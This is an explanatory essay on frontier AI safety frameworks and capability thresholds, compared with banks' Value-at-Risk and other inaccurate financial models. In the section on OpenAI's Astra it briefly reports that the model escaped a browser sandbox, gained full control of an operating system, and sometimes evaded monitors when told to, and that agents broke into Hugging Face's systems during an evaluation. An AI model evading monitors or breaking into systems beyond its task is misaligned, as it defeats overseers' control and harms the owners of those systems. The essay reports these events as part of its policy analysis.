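# Can capability thresholds and risk estimates guide AI safety decisions when they are known to be wrong?

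## What are capability thresholds, risk estimates and Value-at-Risk?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and software and increasingly carry out long tasks on computers without supervision. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy on how it would judge and limit severe risks from such models. OpenAI published one that December. Google DeepMind followed in 2024, the same year that sixteen companies at a summit in Seoul promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. These policies are called frontier safety frameworks. They usually cover biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research or escapes human control.

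Frameworks rely on capability thresholds and risk estimates. A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards or other action. A risk estimate is a judgement, in numbers or in words such as "low", of how likely and how severe a harm is. Developers and their critics agree that both predict poorly. Value-at-Risk (VaR), a measure of how much a portfolio might lose, has the same fault. Banks adopted it in the 1990s and still use it, although it failed in 2008. Their continued use of it suggests that a poor forecast may have other uses. It might work as a coordination device, meaning a shared rule or number that lets people act together without first agreeing on everything else, or as a commitment device, which makes a decision harder to abandon later.

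### From evaluation to release

A framework's central rule is that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place before it goes further. A 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model if its abilities fell well short of the thresholds, or if it had passed one and Anthropic had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place. These safeguards, which Anthropic first applied in May 2025, are aimed mainly at preventing chemical and biological misuse and theft of the model. Under the policy's first edition, Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

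OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, which is supposed to halt until OpenAI has specified what safeguards would be good enough. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a goal.

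OpenAI's model Astra went through the whole sequence in August and September 2026, starting with evaluations, the tests and studies a company uses to judge what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra again did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's protective sandbox, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

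OpenAI acted without waiting for all of this. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It extended its monitoring and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Around the same time, it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. The threshold was only part of the reason for the training pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites an incident during a cyber evaluation in which AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

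On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The evidence included a test using jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping when it should refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI released the model two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day as the release, reports that Astra sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers instructed it to.

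Two steps in this sequence have no defined measure. Somebody had to decide that one browser and one operating system, together with the benchmark results, amounted to "many" hardened systems. They also had to decide how small a risk must be for safeguards to have "sufficiently" minimised it. In OpenAI's procedure, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. The decision about safeguards is a risk estimate expressed in words, so a company using capability thresholds still has to estimate risk when it decides whether to release a model.

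### Why not set a limit on risk itself?

A risk threshold is a stated limit on how likely or how severe a harm may be. Other industries routinely use risk thresholds. In American aviation, for example, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing may have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*). For British nuclear plants, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable if it is above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable if it is below one in a million.

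Limits on risk are attractive because people care about harm, and ability is only a proxy for it. How much harm a capable model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared, and a risk limit accounts for all of these. It also lets a company compare dangers in one unit, whereas capability thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons may unintentionally be set at quite different levels of risk. And if the company fixes the limit beforehand, it cannot see the results and then declare whatever risk it found acceptable.

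Risk is hard to estimate because AI has produced little incident data, the worst outcomes are rare by nature, and researchers understand poorly why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might attack. A hard limit on risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds, which they can test far more reliably.

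To illustrate the middle step with invented figures, suppose a society will accept an increase of at most one in 1,000 in the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack, and that five groups a year try to mount one. Each group's chance of success may then rise by no more than 0.02 percentage points, since five times 0.0002 is 0.001. The capability threshold should be set at the level of ability where a model's uplift (how much better people do with the model than without it) would reach 0.02 percentage points. But if there are 50 such groups, the permissible uplift is only a tenth as large, and the threshold should have been much lower.

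This scheme still relies on the unreliable risk estimate, but uses it earlier, to help decide where to set the capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues accept this, which is why they want risk thresholds to inform the choice of capability thresholds without settling it. The company benefits in two ways. It does the guesswork before a particular product is waiting for release, and the later question is whether a model can do a certain thing, which testers can at least try to answer.

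The recommendation still stands after two years of further work. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that capability thresholds are still the usual criterion and still tend to neglect outside factors such as who the attackers are. The paper cites newer proposals for numerical risk tiers and for modelling particular harm scenarios, but lists tying acceptance criteria to actual harm as an open problem. It also describes a growing reliance on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Companies choose different baselines, including their own previous model and competitors' models, so each increase can look small while the total risk rises.

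Practice has changed more than theory. Companies have put more weight on written argument, whereas Koessler and colleagues expected risk thresholds to gain weight as estimates improved. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risk that remains after its safeguards. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its main claims about misalignment, which means models pursuing aims their developers did not intend, in words. It describes expected harm from the known kind as "low" and an unknown, severe and pervasive kind as "very unlikely". OpenAI is working towards something similar for large training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) takes as its model the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power, but concedes that AI cannot yet match the rigour of those fields.

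### What the thresholds look like

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI announced in August that it would extend its framework, but in September it applied the April 2025 wording to Astra. The table summarizes two thresholds from each company.

| Threshold | Condensed wording | Number? |
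|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known types of chemical or biological weapon | The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | No |
| Anthropic: automated research | The model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress dramatically accelerates, probably because of automation | Yes: cost within a factor of 5; double the rate of progress |
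| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | The model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | No |
| OpenAI: self-improvement, Critical | The model is a superhuman research agent, or brings about a new model generation much faster than in 2024, for several months | Yes: one-fifth of the time |

Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published frameworks in 2025 that set thresholds in very different ways. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in words, based on whether a model's uplift would add to expected harm on a severe scale. xAI used test scores and would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. That figure is easy to check, but it measures how well the model refuses rather than what it can do.

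Companies use numbers in their thresholds where they can count something. Both automated research thresholds, the ones for AI that greatly speeds up AI research itself, refer to the pace of the company's own work. Nobody has a comparable count for "significantly help". Even the numerical thresholds need a good deal of interpretation. Anthropic explains that doubling the rate of progress means achieving in one year what would otherwise take two. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, a ninefold advance in all, then a doubled rate means a 9 × 9, or 81-fold, advance in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress. The company must also establish what the normal rate would have been, and find it plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computers, accounts for much of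 the difference. It may count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

The two companies also set different thresholds for the same danger. OpenAI's is a fivefold speed-up over 2024, and Anthropic's is a doubling over a baseline without significant help from AI. The measures are not identical, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but Anthropic's threshold would apparently be reached much earlier. Once its threshold is reached, OpenAI's framework requires a halt until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's framework, since a rewrite in February 2026, lists measures the company will take regardless of its rivals and separately recommends stricter ones for the whole industry. Anthropic binds itself to the stricter measures only in certain situations, depending on what competitors do. A provision that lets a company relax its safeguards if rivals do not match them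 is called a competitor clause.

OpenAI's framework counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A risk threshold would also specify the probability of such a harm, which this definition leaves out.

### What the law adds

GovAI observes that voluntary frameworks became a foundation for regulation. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow a framework. It must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what they do in response, but developers choose the thresholds themselves. The law itself defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, which is a far lower bar than OpenAI's "severe harm". New York's RAISE Act imposes broadly the same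 duties and gives companies 72 hours to report a serious safety incident.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It is more specific about form, requiring signatories to define measurable tiers for each severe risk. The tiers are defined in terms of capabilities and, optionally, risk estimates, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. OpenAI (2026) keeps a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, with the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. None of the three texts specifies what level of capability is too high.

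### Value-at-Risk

Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a set small probability over a set period. The one-day 99% VaR is the smallest amount that tomorrow's loss has at most a 1% chance of exceeding. A bank with a one-day 99% VaR of $50 million should lose more than $50 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year.

One common way to calculate the 99% VaR is to take the price movements of the past 500 trading days, apply each day's movements to today's portfolio, and find the loss that would be exceeded on only five of those days. This method assumes that tomorrow will resemble some day in the sample. Another way is to assume a shape for the distribution of gains and losses. If they follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of $21.5 million, the 99% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or about $50 million.

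Neither calculation measures how large the loss will be on the hundredth day. On the bell curve, the average loss on days beyond the VaR, called the expected shortfall, is about $57 million, only slightly more than the VaR of $50 million. A second portfolio could also lose more than $50 million on one day in 100, but lose $1 billion on half of those days. Its VaR would be the same, but its expected shortfall would be over $500 million.

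VaR has a major advantage over AI risk estimates: it can be checked against actual losses every day. A day when the loss exceeds VaR is called an exception, and comparing a model's past forecasts with what happened is called backtesting. In a year of 250 trading days, a correct 99% model should produce about 2.5 exceptions. If exceptions are independent, it would produce ten or more in fewer than one year in a thousand, so a bank that counts ten has good reason to think its model is wrong. A bank that also forbids a trading desk to run a VaR above $50 million is using a risk threshold to make decisions directly, which Koessler and colleagues think AI companies cannot yet do safely.

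### Three ways to be wrong

A threshold or an estimate can fail as a forecast. A VaR model fails this way when losses exceed its estimate too often, and a year or two of trading will usually expose a bad model. The same check hardly works for AI catastrophes. Suppose a company estimates the yearly chance of a disaster at one in 1,000, but the true chance is one in 100. The probability of ten years without a disaster is then 90%, compared with 99% if the company were right, so a decade without one provides almost no evidence about which figure is correct.

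Sometimes nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI was in this position with Astra on 7 August, as was Anthropic in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6 and the automated research threshold then in force. Anthropic determined that the model had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI immediately applied stricter controls. Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do, regardless of the threshold, for every model clearly more capable than an earlier one. Banks have a milder version of this problem, because two respectable VaR models can put the same portfolio on different sides of a limit.

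Finally, a threshold may not be set where the danger begins, in which case a company can measure its model perfectly and still be misled. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, makes this criticism of the High threshold for cybersecurity, which is based on automating attacks, because AI might "massively boost" human attackers well before it automates their work. The portfolio with the hidden billion-dollar loss is the banking equivalent, because the loss lies beyond the cutoff that VaR uses. Koessler and colleagues point out that a threshold may also be too strict if it is based on what a model could conceivably do, without considering how likely anyone is to do it. More testing does not fix a misplaced threshold. The company has to move it, as Anthropic did in May 2026, when it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the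 threat model of concern".

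## How can an inaccurate number be useful?

Economists and bankers argued over this question long before AI companies set thresholds. In *Blame the Models* (2008), Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, complained that having a number for risk seemed to be "more important than having a number which is correct". To show how poor the numbers were, he took one of the easiest cases in finance, a $1,000 holding of IBM shares, and calculated its one-day 99% VaR for 1 May 2008 by five common methods, using one, four and ten years of past prices. The results ranged from $17.70 to $32.60. Even the simplest method, which looks up the worst days in the sample, gave $22.80, $17.70 or $29.90 depending on how far back the sample went. Backtesting can identify a model that is badly wrong, but Danielsson saw no satisfactory way to choose among these. A proper test generally needs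 at least five years of data, and by then the market may have changed.

Danielsson was puzzled that people who distrusted risk models kept recommending them. Jan-Peter Onstwedder, a risk manager, gave one answer in a comment on a 2011 column by Danielsson. He accepted that any model based on the past has shortcomings, but he needed something "practical, objective, and understandable to measure risk, set and enforce limits", and to get people talking about their positions when it mattered. He asked the critics to offer an alternative.

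A later article on VoxEU, the economics website that had carried the column, quoted the comment and replied to it. Its main objection is that traders who must stay under a risk limit look for positions with high returns and low reported risk, which tend to be the ones whose risk the model underestimates. The article calls this error maximisation. A small flaw in the model can lead to a large exposure, and the harm grows as more banks use the model and as the limit constrains traders more.

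Danielsson does see a use for the models. In *What are risk models good for?* he imagines three traders, Ann, Bill and Jo, who trade the same things. If Ann's VaR suddenly rises relative to the other two, something has happened, even if only the model has gone wrong, and an intelligent risk manager will look into it. A poor model can still be useful here because an error that affects all three traders equally doesn't change the comparison. So he and Onstwedder agree that a bad number can start a good discussion, but whether it can also serve as a hard limit remains in dispute.

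People use a number like VaR or a capability threshold to predict what will happen, to coordinate with one another, to commit themselves to a later decision, and to inform outsiders. Prediction needs the most accuracy, because a forecast is only as useful as it is accurate. Danielsson thinks risk models can predict small, frequent losses, for which there is plenty of data. He has also seen supervisors require banks to calculate the annual loss expected once in a thousand years, and he thinks the resulting figures are meaningless.

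### Coordinating

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, described a pure case of coordination in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people in New Haven how they would meet someone in New York with no agreed time or place and no way to communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point. A focal point has to stand out, but it cannot be inaccurate, because the right answer is whatever the other person chooses. Schelling also used the idea to explain why the European armies of the Second World War could keep to a rule of no poison gas. A rule that allowed some gas would have required them to agree on how much, where and against whom.

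Financial markets are a harder test than meeting places, because a wrong price loses money. Millo and MacKenzie (2009), in *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, argue that modern financial risk management owes its success mainly to its usefulness for communication and organisation, and less to its accuracy. They studied the American market in stock options, which are contracts that give the buyer a right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in 1973, a few weeks before the publication of the Black-Scholes-Merton model, which calculates what an option should cost. At first, lone traders carried printed sheets of calculated prices around the trading floor. *Building a Boundary Object* (2007), a working paper in which Millo and MacKenzie make the same argument, reports that as firms grew to dozens of traders in several cities, they began using the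 model to estimate what would happen to a whole portfolio if the market moved by, say, 10% the next day. Value at risk (VaR) later incorporated the same principle.

Traders, the clearinghouse and the regulator each meant something different by risk. Traders worried about prices moving the wrong way. The clearinghouse, which stands between buyer and seller and guarantees the contract, worried about traders who could not pay. The regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), worried about brokers' customers losing money on positions they had never chosen. In the late 1970s the clearinghouse worked out each trader's collateral by breaking the portfolio down every night into standard strategies, which was slow and led to disputes with traders over which breakdown was right. By the mid-1980s it was turning to the model instead, and setting collateral by the worst loss in a set of simulated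 market moves. Traders and the clearinghouse still disagreed about how risky a position was, but they now measured risk in the same way, which made the disagreements easier to discuss.

The model failed in the crash of October 1987. Some systems showed higher prices for options to buy a share than for the share itself, which makes no sense. Yet in 1994 the SEC, which had been sceptical before the crash, accepted the model for calculating how much capital brokers must hold. The official who led the SEC's review knew that the model would not provide enough capital in a crisis: "So the model is always wrong!" But the SEC had designed the capital rule to protect customers from a reckless broker's losses, not from a general crash. Almost everyone in the market was also already using the model.

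Accuracy still played a part in this decision. In 1990 and 1991, when markets were calm, the SEC and the clearinghouse compared the model with the old rule, and the model came closer to the actual gains and losses. So the model was accurate enough for the conditions the SEC had in mind, and its worst errors came in conditions the rule did not cover. AI companies cannot defend their capability thresholds this way, because those thresholds exist to deal with rare and extreme harms.

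*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) examines a model that its own users disliked. The Gaussian copula estimates how likely the loans or bonds in a pool are to default together. Banks used it to value collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which divide the income and losses from such a pool into slices called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only if many borrowers default. Five modellers gave their opinions of the Gaussian copula in interviews before the crisis of 2007–08, so hindsight could not have influenced their answers. Four were critical. The fifth, the most junior, came closest to defending it but admitted that it underestimated extreme events.

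Their main complaint was that the model could not fit the market without breaking its own assumptions. The correlation between defaults is a property of the pool, so a single figure should have worked for every tranche of the same CDO, but it never did. The safest tranche always needed a higher figure than the middle ones. One modeller agreed with those who called the method "an elaborate interpolation" rather than a model.

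Better models became available, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched to one. The others had practical reasons to keep the old model. Traders used it to communicate with each other. Two of them could agree on a correlation of 12% in the evening and work out the price the next morning, after the market had moved. Accountants and risk controllers also used it, and if they accepted a trader's valuation, the trader could book the expected profit from a ten-year deal on the first day and receive a bonus for it. Someone with a better model would have looked badly hedged to the risk controllers, and might have lost money for years while the rest of the market set prices the old way. J.P. Morgan's modellers developed the version that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only a year later, because everyone else had.

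This kind of coordination required banks to get matching numbers from their models. Dealers quoted a tranche by its spread, the interest it paid above a benchmark rate. Two banks could enter the same correlation into their own versions of the model and get spreads of 0.99 and 1.01 percentage points, a difference large enough to prevent a deal. In 2004 J.P. Morgan offered the market a simple spreadsheet that would give everyone the same answer. A member of the team hoped that if everyone agreed on it, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not". But the spreadsheet treated all the debts in a pool as identical. This was harmless for quoting prices but absurd for working out hedges, and rival banks went around saying that J.P. Morgan had an inaccurate model. The spreadsheet had some success in Europe but little in the United States.

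A number used for coordination can be somewhat inaccurate, but everyone who calculates it must get the same result, and it must be good enough that nobody gains by abandoning it alone. Problems start when people also use that number to make predictions.

### Committing

The best-known argument for committing to a rule in advance is in Kydland and Prescott (1977), *Rules Rather than Discretion*. They show that even a government that shares everyone's aims and knows exactly what its policies will do can do worse by choosing the best policy each time than by following a rule. Suppose that nobody ought to build on a certain flood plain. Once people have built houses there, the best policy is to protect them with dams. People expect this, so they build. If they had believed that the government would refuse to build dams, they would not have built houses there, and nobody would have needed the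 dams.

Kydland and Prescott apply the same reasoning to inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected:

*unemployment = natural rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)*

Here λ is a positive constant. Whatever inflation people expect, the government is tempted to create a little more to reduce unemployment. People know this, so they raise their expectations until any further inflation would do the government more harm than good. Expected and actual inflation are then equal, so the term in brackets is zero and unemployment is at its natural rate. With a rule of stable prices, the country would have had the same unemployment and no inflation.

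The argument for rules applies only if people's behaviour today depends on what they expect the policymaker to do later. Otherwise, choosing afresh each time does no harm. So it matters for an AI company whether anyone is planning around its threshold. A rival might be doing so when deciding whether to slow down, and a security team might when deciding whether to start work on safeguards that take a year to build. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" after Twenty-Five Years*, adds that rules are also useful for a simpler reason, because the people in charge are sometimes misguided, greedy or short-sighted, and a rule that is hard to change limits the damage they can do.

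Kydland and Prescott assume perfect knowledge, so their argument doesn't yet show that a commitment can rest on a bad measurement. Stokey addresses measurement using a model by the economists Andrew Atkeson and Patrick Kehoe. A central bank wants the public to believe that it will keep inflation low. It can promise a certain exchange rate, which anyone can check, or a certain growth rate of the money supply, which people can only infer from the inflation that follows. If the money supply is more closely linked to inflation, a bank that can bind itself irrevocably should promise money growth, but a bank that has only its reputation may do better to promise an exchange rate. If it promises money growth, the public will sometimes mistake bad luck for cheating and stop trusting the bank even though it kept its word. To avoid this, the bank should accept a somewhat looser link to inflation, but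 only up to a point.

Stokey's result is relevant to capability thresholds because no AI company can bind itself irrevocably. xAI's limit on answers to forbidden questions resembles the exchange rate, since it is easy to check but only loosely related to harm. A threshold such as "significantly help" is more closely related to the danger, but when a company declares that its model falls below it, outsiders can't easily tell whether that judgement is fair or just convenient. When thresholds serve as commitments, companies should be willing to give up some accuracy to make them easier to check.

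### Informing outsiders

The historian Theodore Porter finds in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professions usually adopt fixed methods of calculation under pressure from people who distrust them. British actuaries in the 1850s, whose standing was secure, told Parliament that no formula could replace their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which faced powerful opponents including railway companies, electric utilities and rival agencies, turned cost-benefit analysis into an elaborate set of rules. Porter describes quantification as "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". A fixed method appeals to outsiders because it leaves the experts less room for favouritism. Porter's cases explain why people trust numbers, but they don't show whether that trust is justified.

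Outsiders also find it harder to adjust for a number's faults. The modellers on the banks' derivatives desks knew what was wrong with the Gaussian copula and adjusted for it. Credit-rating agencies used models from the same family to grade CDOs, and many investors looked only at the grade. In 2001, Standard & Poor's introduced a system that assumed a correlation of 0.3 both between mortgage-backed securities of the same type and between companies in the same industry. Anyone could download the software, and MacKenzie and Spears interviewed people who had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool of debts, and so probably the riskiest, that would still earn the top grade for a large enough part of the CDO.

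Citigroup lost $34 billion on CDOs made from mortgage-backed and similar securities, and the insurer AIG lost $33 billion. The derivatives desks that distrusted the model also lost money, but on a scale closer to $1 billion. MacKenzie and Spears point to the organisations that used the Gaussian copula rather than the copula itself. They also point to rules that let many investment managers buy only securities with good ratings, which gave everyone a reason to game the ratings. Danielsson suspects that many buyers knew the risks were higher than the ratings implied. Some top-rated investment vehicles paid two percentage points more than top-rated companies, which is hard to explain if the risks were the same. He thinks a pension fund manager who bought them was probably getting round a restriction on risky assets.

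A number is useful to outsiders only if it is fairly accurate or comes with an honest account of how wrong it could be. The VoxEU article suggests that users often prefer to leave that account out. They have to convince a boss, a client or a regulator, and a figure looks less objective with a margin of error.

### A line at 100

It matters who controls the errors. Suppose a framework requires stronger safeguards for models above 100 on some scale of ability, and a model's true level is 110. The company's test has errors that follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10, so it scores the model below 100 about 16% of the time. If the tester can lower the score by 10 through convenient choices, such as giving the model less time or poorer tools, the test scores it below 100 half the time.

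| How the company tests the model | Line | Chance of missing the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One unbiased run | 100 | 16% |
| One run, score lowered by 10 | 100 | 50% |
| One run, score lowered by 10 | 90 | 16% |
| One run, score lowered by 20 | 90 | 50% |
| Average of four unbiased runs | 100 | 2% |
| Lowest of four unbiased runs | 100 | 50% |

If every score is 10 points too low for some fixed reason, moving the line from 100 to 90 solves the problem. But if the company chooses the bias, it can respond to the new line by lowering its score by 20 points instead. A regulator could try to estimate the most that any company can take off its score and lower the line by that amount, but this penalises companies that test honestly. For an honest company with a model at 90, moving the line from 100 to 90 would raise the chance of a false alarm from 16% to 50%, giving the company a good reason to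 start lowering its own scores.

Extra testing reduces only the random part of the error. Averaging four independent runs cuts the standard deviation to 5, which puts the line two standard deviations below the model's true level. But if the company lowers every score by 10, the average of four runs is as likely to miss the crossing as a single run lowered by the same amount. Extra runs also make the crossing easier to hide if the company can choose which one to report. The chance that all four unbiased runs score above 100 is 0.84 to the fourth power, or about a half. Reporting only the lowest score would therefore miss the crossing about as often as taking 10 points off a single run, without falsifying any result.

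### When is an inaccurate threshold good enough?

The cases and the example suggest four conditions for an inaccurate number to be useful: a shared measure, errors of known direction or size, little room for manipulation, and consequences when a model crosses the threshold. Some uses need fewer. People trying to meet at a station don't need a penalty for waiting at the wrong one, and a company that only wants to hold itself to its own decision doesn't need to share a measure with its rivals. A threshold meant to coordinate an industry and bind its members needs all four.

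Without a shared measure, each party can pick the method that suits it. A bank with Danielsson's IBM shares could have reported a VaR of $18 or $33 and defended either. One of his five methods gives very little weight to older prices, and it produced $21.30 whichever sample he used. If all banks had agreed on that method, their figures would have been comparable, though not necessarily right. The VoxEU article warns against such agreement and recommends that banks use a variety of models, because banks that share a model all miss the same risks. This objection is strong where the people subject to the limit can choose their risks, as traders can. One way to meet it is to keep a single measure for the limit and use others to look for what it misses. Danielsson (2016) recommends something similar in *Why do we rely so much on models*, where he describes a sceptical risk manager who runs several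 models in parallel and adds information from outside them.

A company that knows the size of the errors can build in a margin. In the example, if the test remains unbiased, moving the line to 90 reduces the chance of missing a model at 110 from 16% to 2%, but causes more false alarms. The company has to know how large the errors are in the cases that matter, though. Danielsson, James and colleagues (2017) found in *Model risk of risk models* that financial risk models give similar readings in calm periods and diverge much more when markets are in distress. If the AI test's standard deviation were 30 for an unfamiliar kind of model, the chance of missing one at 110 would be 37%, and moving the line to 90 would only reduce it to 25%.

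Room for manipulation is the hardest of the four to deal with by adjusting the line, as the table shows, so the remedy has to come from the testing procedure. A company can set the test conditions and the number of runs in advance, report every run, or let someone else do the testing. These steps stop the company from adding errors of its own, but they do not change the test's random errors.

Larger consequences can make up for some inaccuracy in a test. Suppose that a company would save $10 million by skipping safeguards but must pay a fine if the test shows that its model has crossed the threshold. If the test catches 84% of crossings, a $12 million fine is enough to make skipping the safeguards cost more than it saves, on average. If the test catches half of them, the fine has to be more than $20 million. Without a fine or other consequence, even a perfect test gives the company no reason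 to change its plans. But larger consequences also give the company more reason to lower the score. Banks have had this problem with VaR, and AI companies face it when a threshold would block a release. A regulator who doubles the fine without restricting the company's choices about testing may get lower scores instead of better safeguards.

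## How did Value-at-Risk become the standard measure of bank risk?

In the 1980s a large bank might trade government bonds, currencies, oil and options on all of them, and each trading desk measured its risk in its own way. Bond traders watched how much they would lose if interest rates rose. Options traders watched delta, the change in a position's value when the price of the underlying asset moves slightly. A desk could manage its own risk with these measures, but nobody could add them up for the whole bank. As Holton (2002) puts it in *History of Value-at-Risk*, "you can't aggregate a crude oil delta with a JPY delta" (JPY is the Japanese yen).

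J.P. Morgan limited the face value of what its traders held. Face values are easy to add up but a poor guide to risk. A trader could fill a $100 million limit with three-month Treasury bills or with 30-year bonds. If interest rates rose by one percentage point, the bills would lose about $250,000 and the bonds more than $10 million.

The SEC came closer to a common measure in 1980, when it revised its capital rule for American securities firms. It used past returns on each type of security to estimate how much capital a firm would need to cover its losses, with 95% confidence, over the 30 days it might take to wind the firm up. Holton considers this a rudimentary form of VaR. Securities firms soon adapted the method for internal use, and one divided US Treasury securities alone into 27 categories. But the SEC gave firms little credit for hedges between positions in different categories.

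### One figure for the whole bank

In the late 1980s J.P. Morgan began to express all its trading risk as an amount of money it might lose by the next day. Every day the trading desks emailed in how sensitive their positions were to several hundred interest rates, exchange rates and other prices. The bank combined these with a table of how much each price tended to move and how closely the prices moved together. Assuming that gains and losses followed a bell curve, it calculated a one-day 95% Value-at-Risk (VaR) for the whole firm. From 1990 the bank reported this figure at a daily 4:15 pm meeting and then to its chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. J.P. Morgan also replaced its face-value limits with VaR limits.

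With a bell curve, two desks with VaRs of A and B have a combined VaR of

*√(A² + B² + 2ρAB)*

where ρ is the correlation between their results. Desks with VaRs of $30 million and $40 million have a combined VaR of $70 million if they always gain and lose together (ρ = 1), $50 million if their results are unrelated (ρ = 0), and $36 million if they partly hedge each other (ρ = −0.5). Executives could now see the bank's total risk and compare an oil desk with a bond desk. Traders gained too, because a hedged position used up less of their limit.

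The total depends heavily on the correlations, though. *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk* (Hendricks and Hirtle, 1997), by two officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, uses BankAmerica as an example. The bank's average daily VaR in 1996 was $42 million assuming its broad categories of risk all moved together, but $18 million assuming they were unrelated.

### Giving the method away

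In 1993 Weatherstone led a study of derivatives for the Group of Thirty, a body of senior bankers, officials and academics. The study recommended that dealers measure their risk with VaR and with stress tests, which estimate the loss in a particular bad scenario. In a survey for the group, 30% of the 80 dealers who replied already used VaR to support their risk limits, and another 10% planned to.

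The same year, J.P. Morgan demonstrated its system at a conference for clients, and some of them asked to buy or lease it. The bank did not sell software, so Till Guldimann, who ran its research for clients, proposed publishing the method and the data instead. J.P. Morgan released them for free in October 1994 as RiskMetrics. According to WatersTechnology's *Morgan' Riskmetrics Crunches Numbers On Suns ... For Now*, each day users could download 328 volatilities and 53,628 correlations, one for each pair of prices.

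Holton thinks RiskMetrics was no technical breakthrough and was arguably cruder than methods already in print. But it made VaR widely known, and the timing helped. California's Orange County lost $1.7 billion on its investments in 1994, and in February 1995 one trader's $1.4 billion loss bankrupted Barings, a British bank founded in 1762. Managers elsewhere wanted to know whether they could suffer similar losses. They could now use a method that carried a famous bank's name, and software companies were selling programs to run it.

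The method was easy to use because it made large approximations. In the teaching case *Value at Risk (A)*, Glasserman (1999) calls the bell curve "altogether unpalatable" for options, but adds that J.P. Morgan had said from the start that RiskMetrics did not suit portfolios containing them. Companies that implemented the same published method could also get different answers. Holton describes a 1997 test in which Marshall and Siegel gave the same portfolios and data to eleven software companies that had implemented RiskMetrics. The standard deviation of the companies' answers was only 1% of the typical answer for currency forwards, but 17% for bonds and 21% for interest rate swaps.

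### Why regulators let banks measure their own risk

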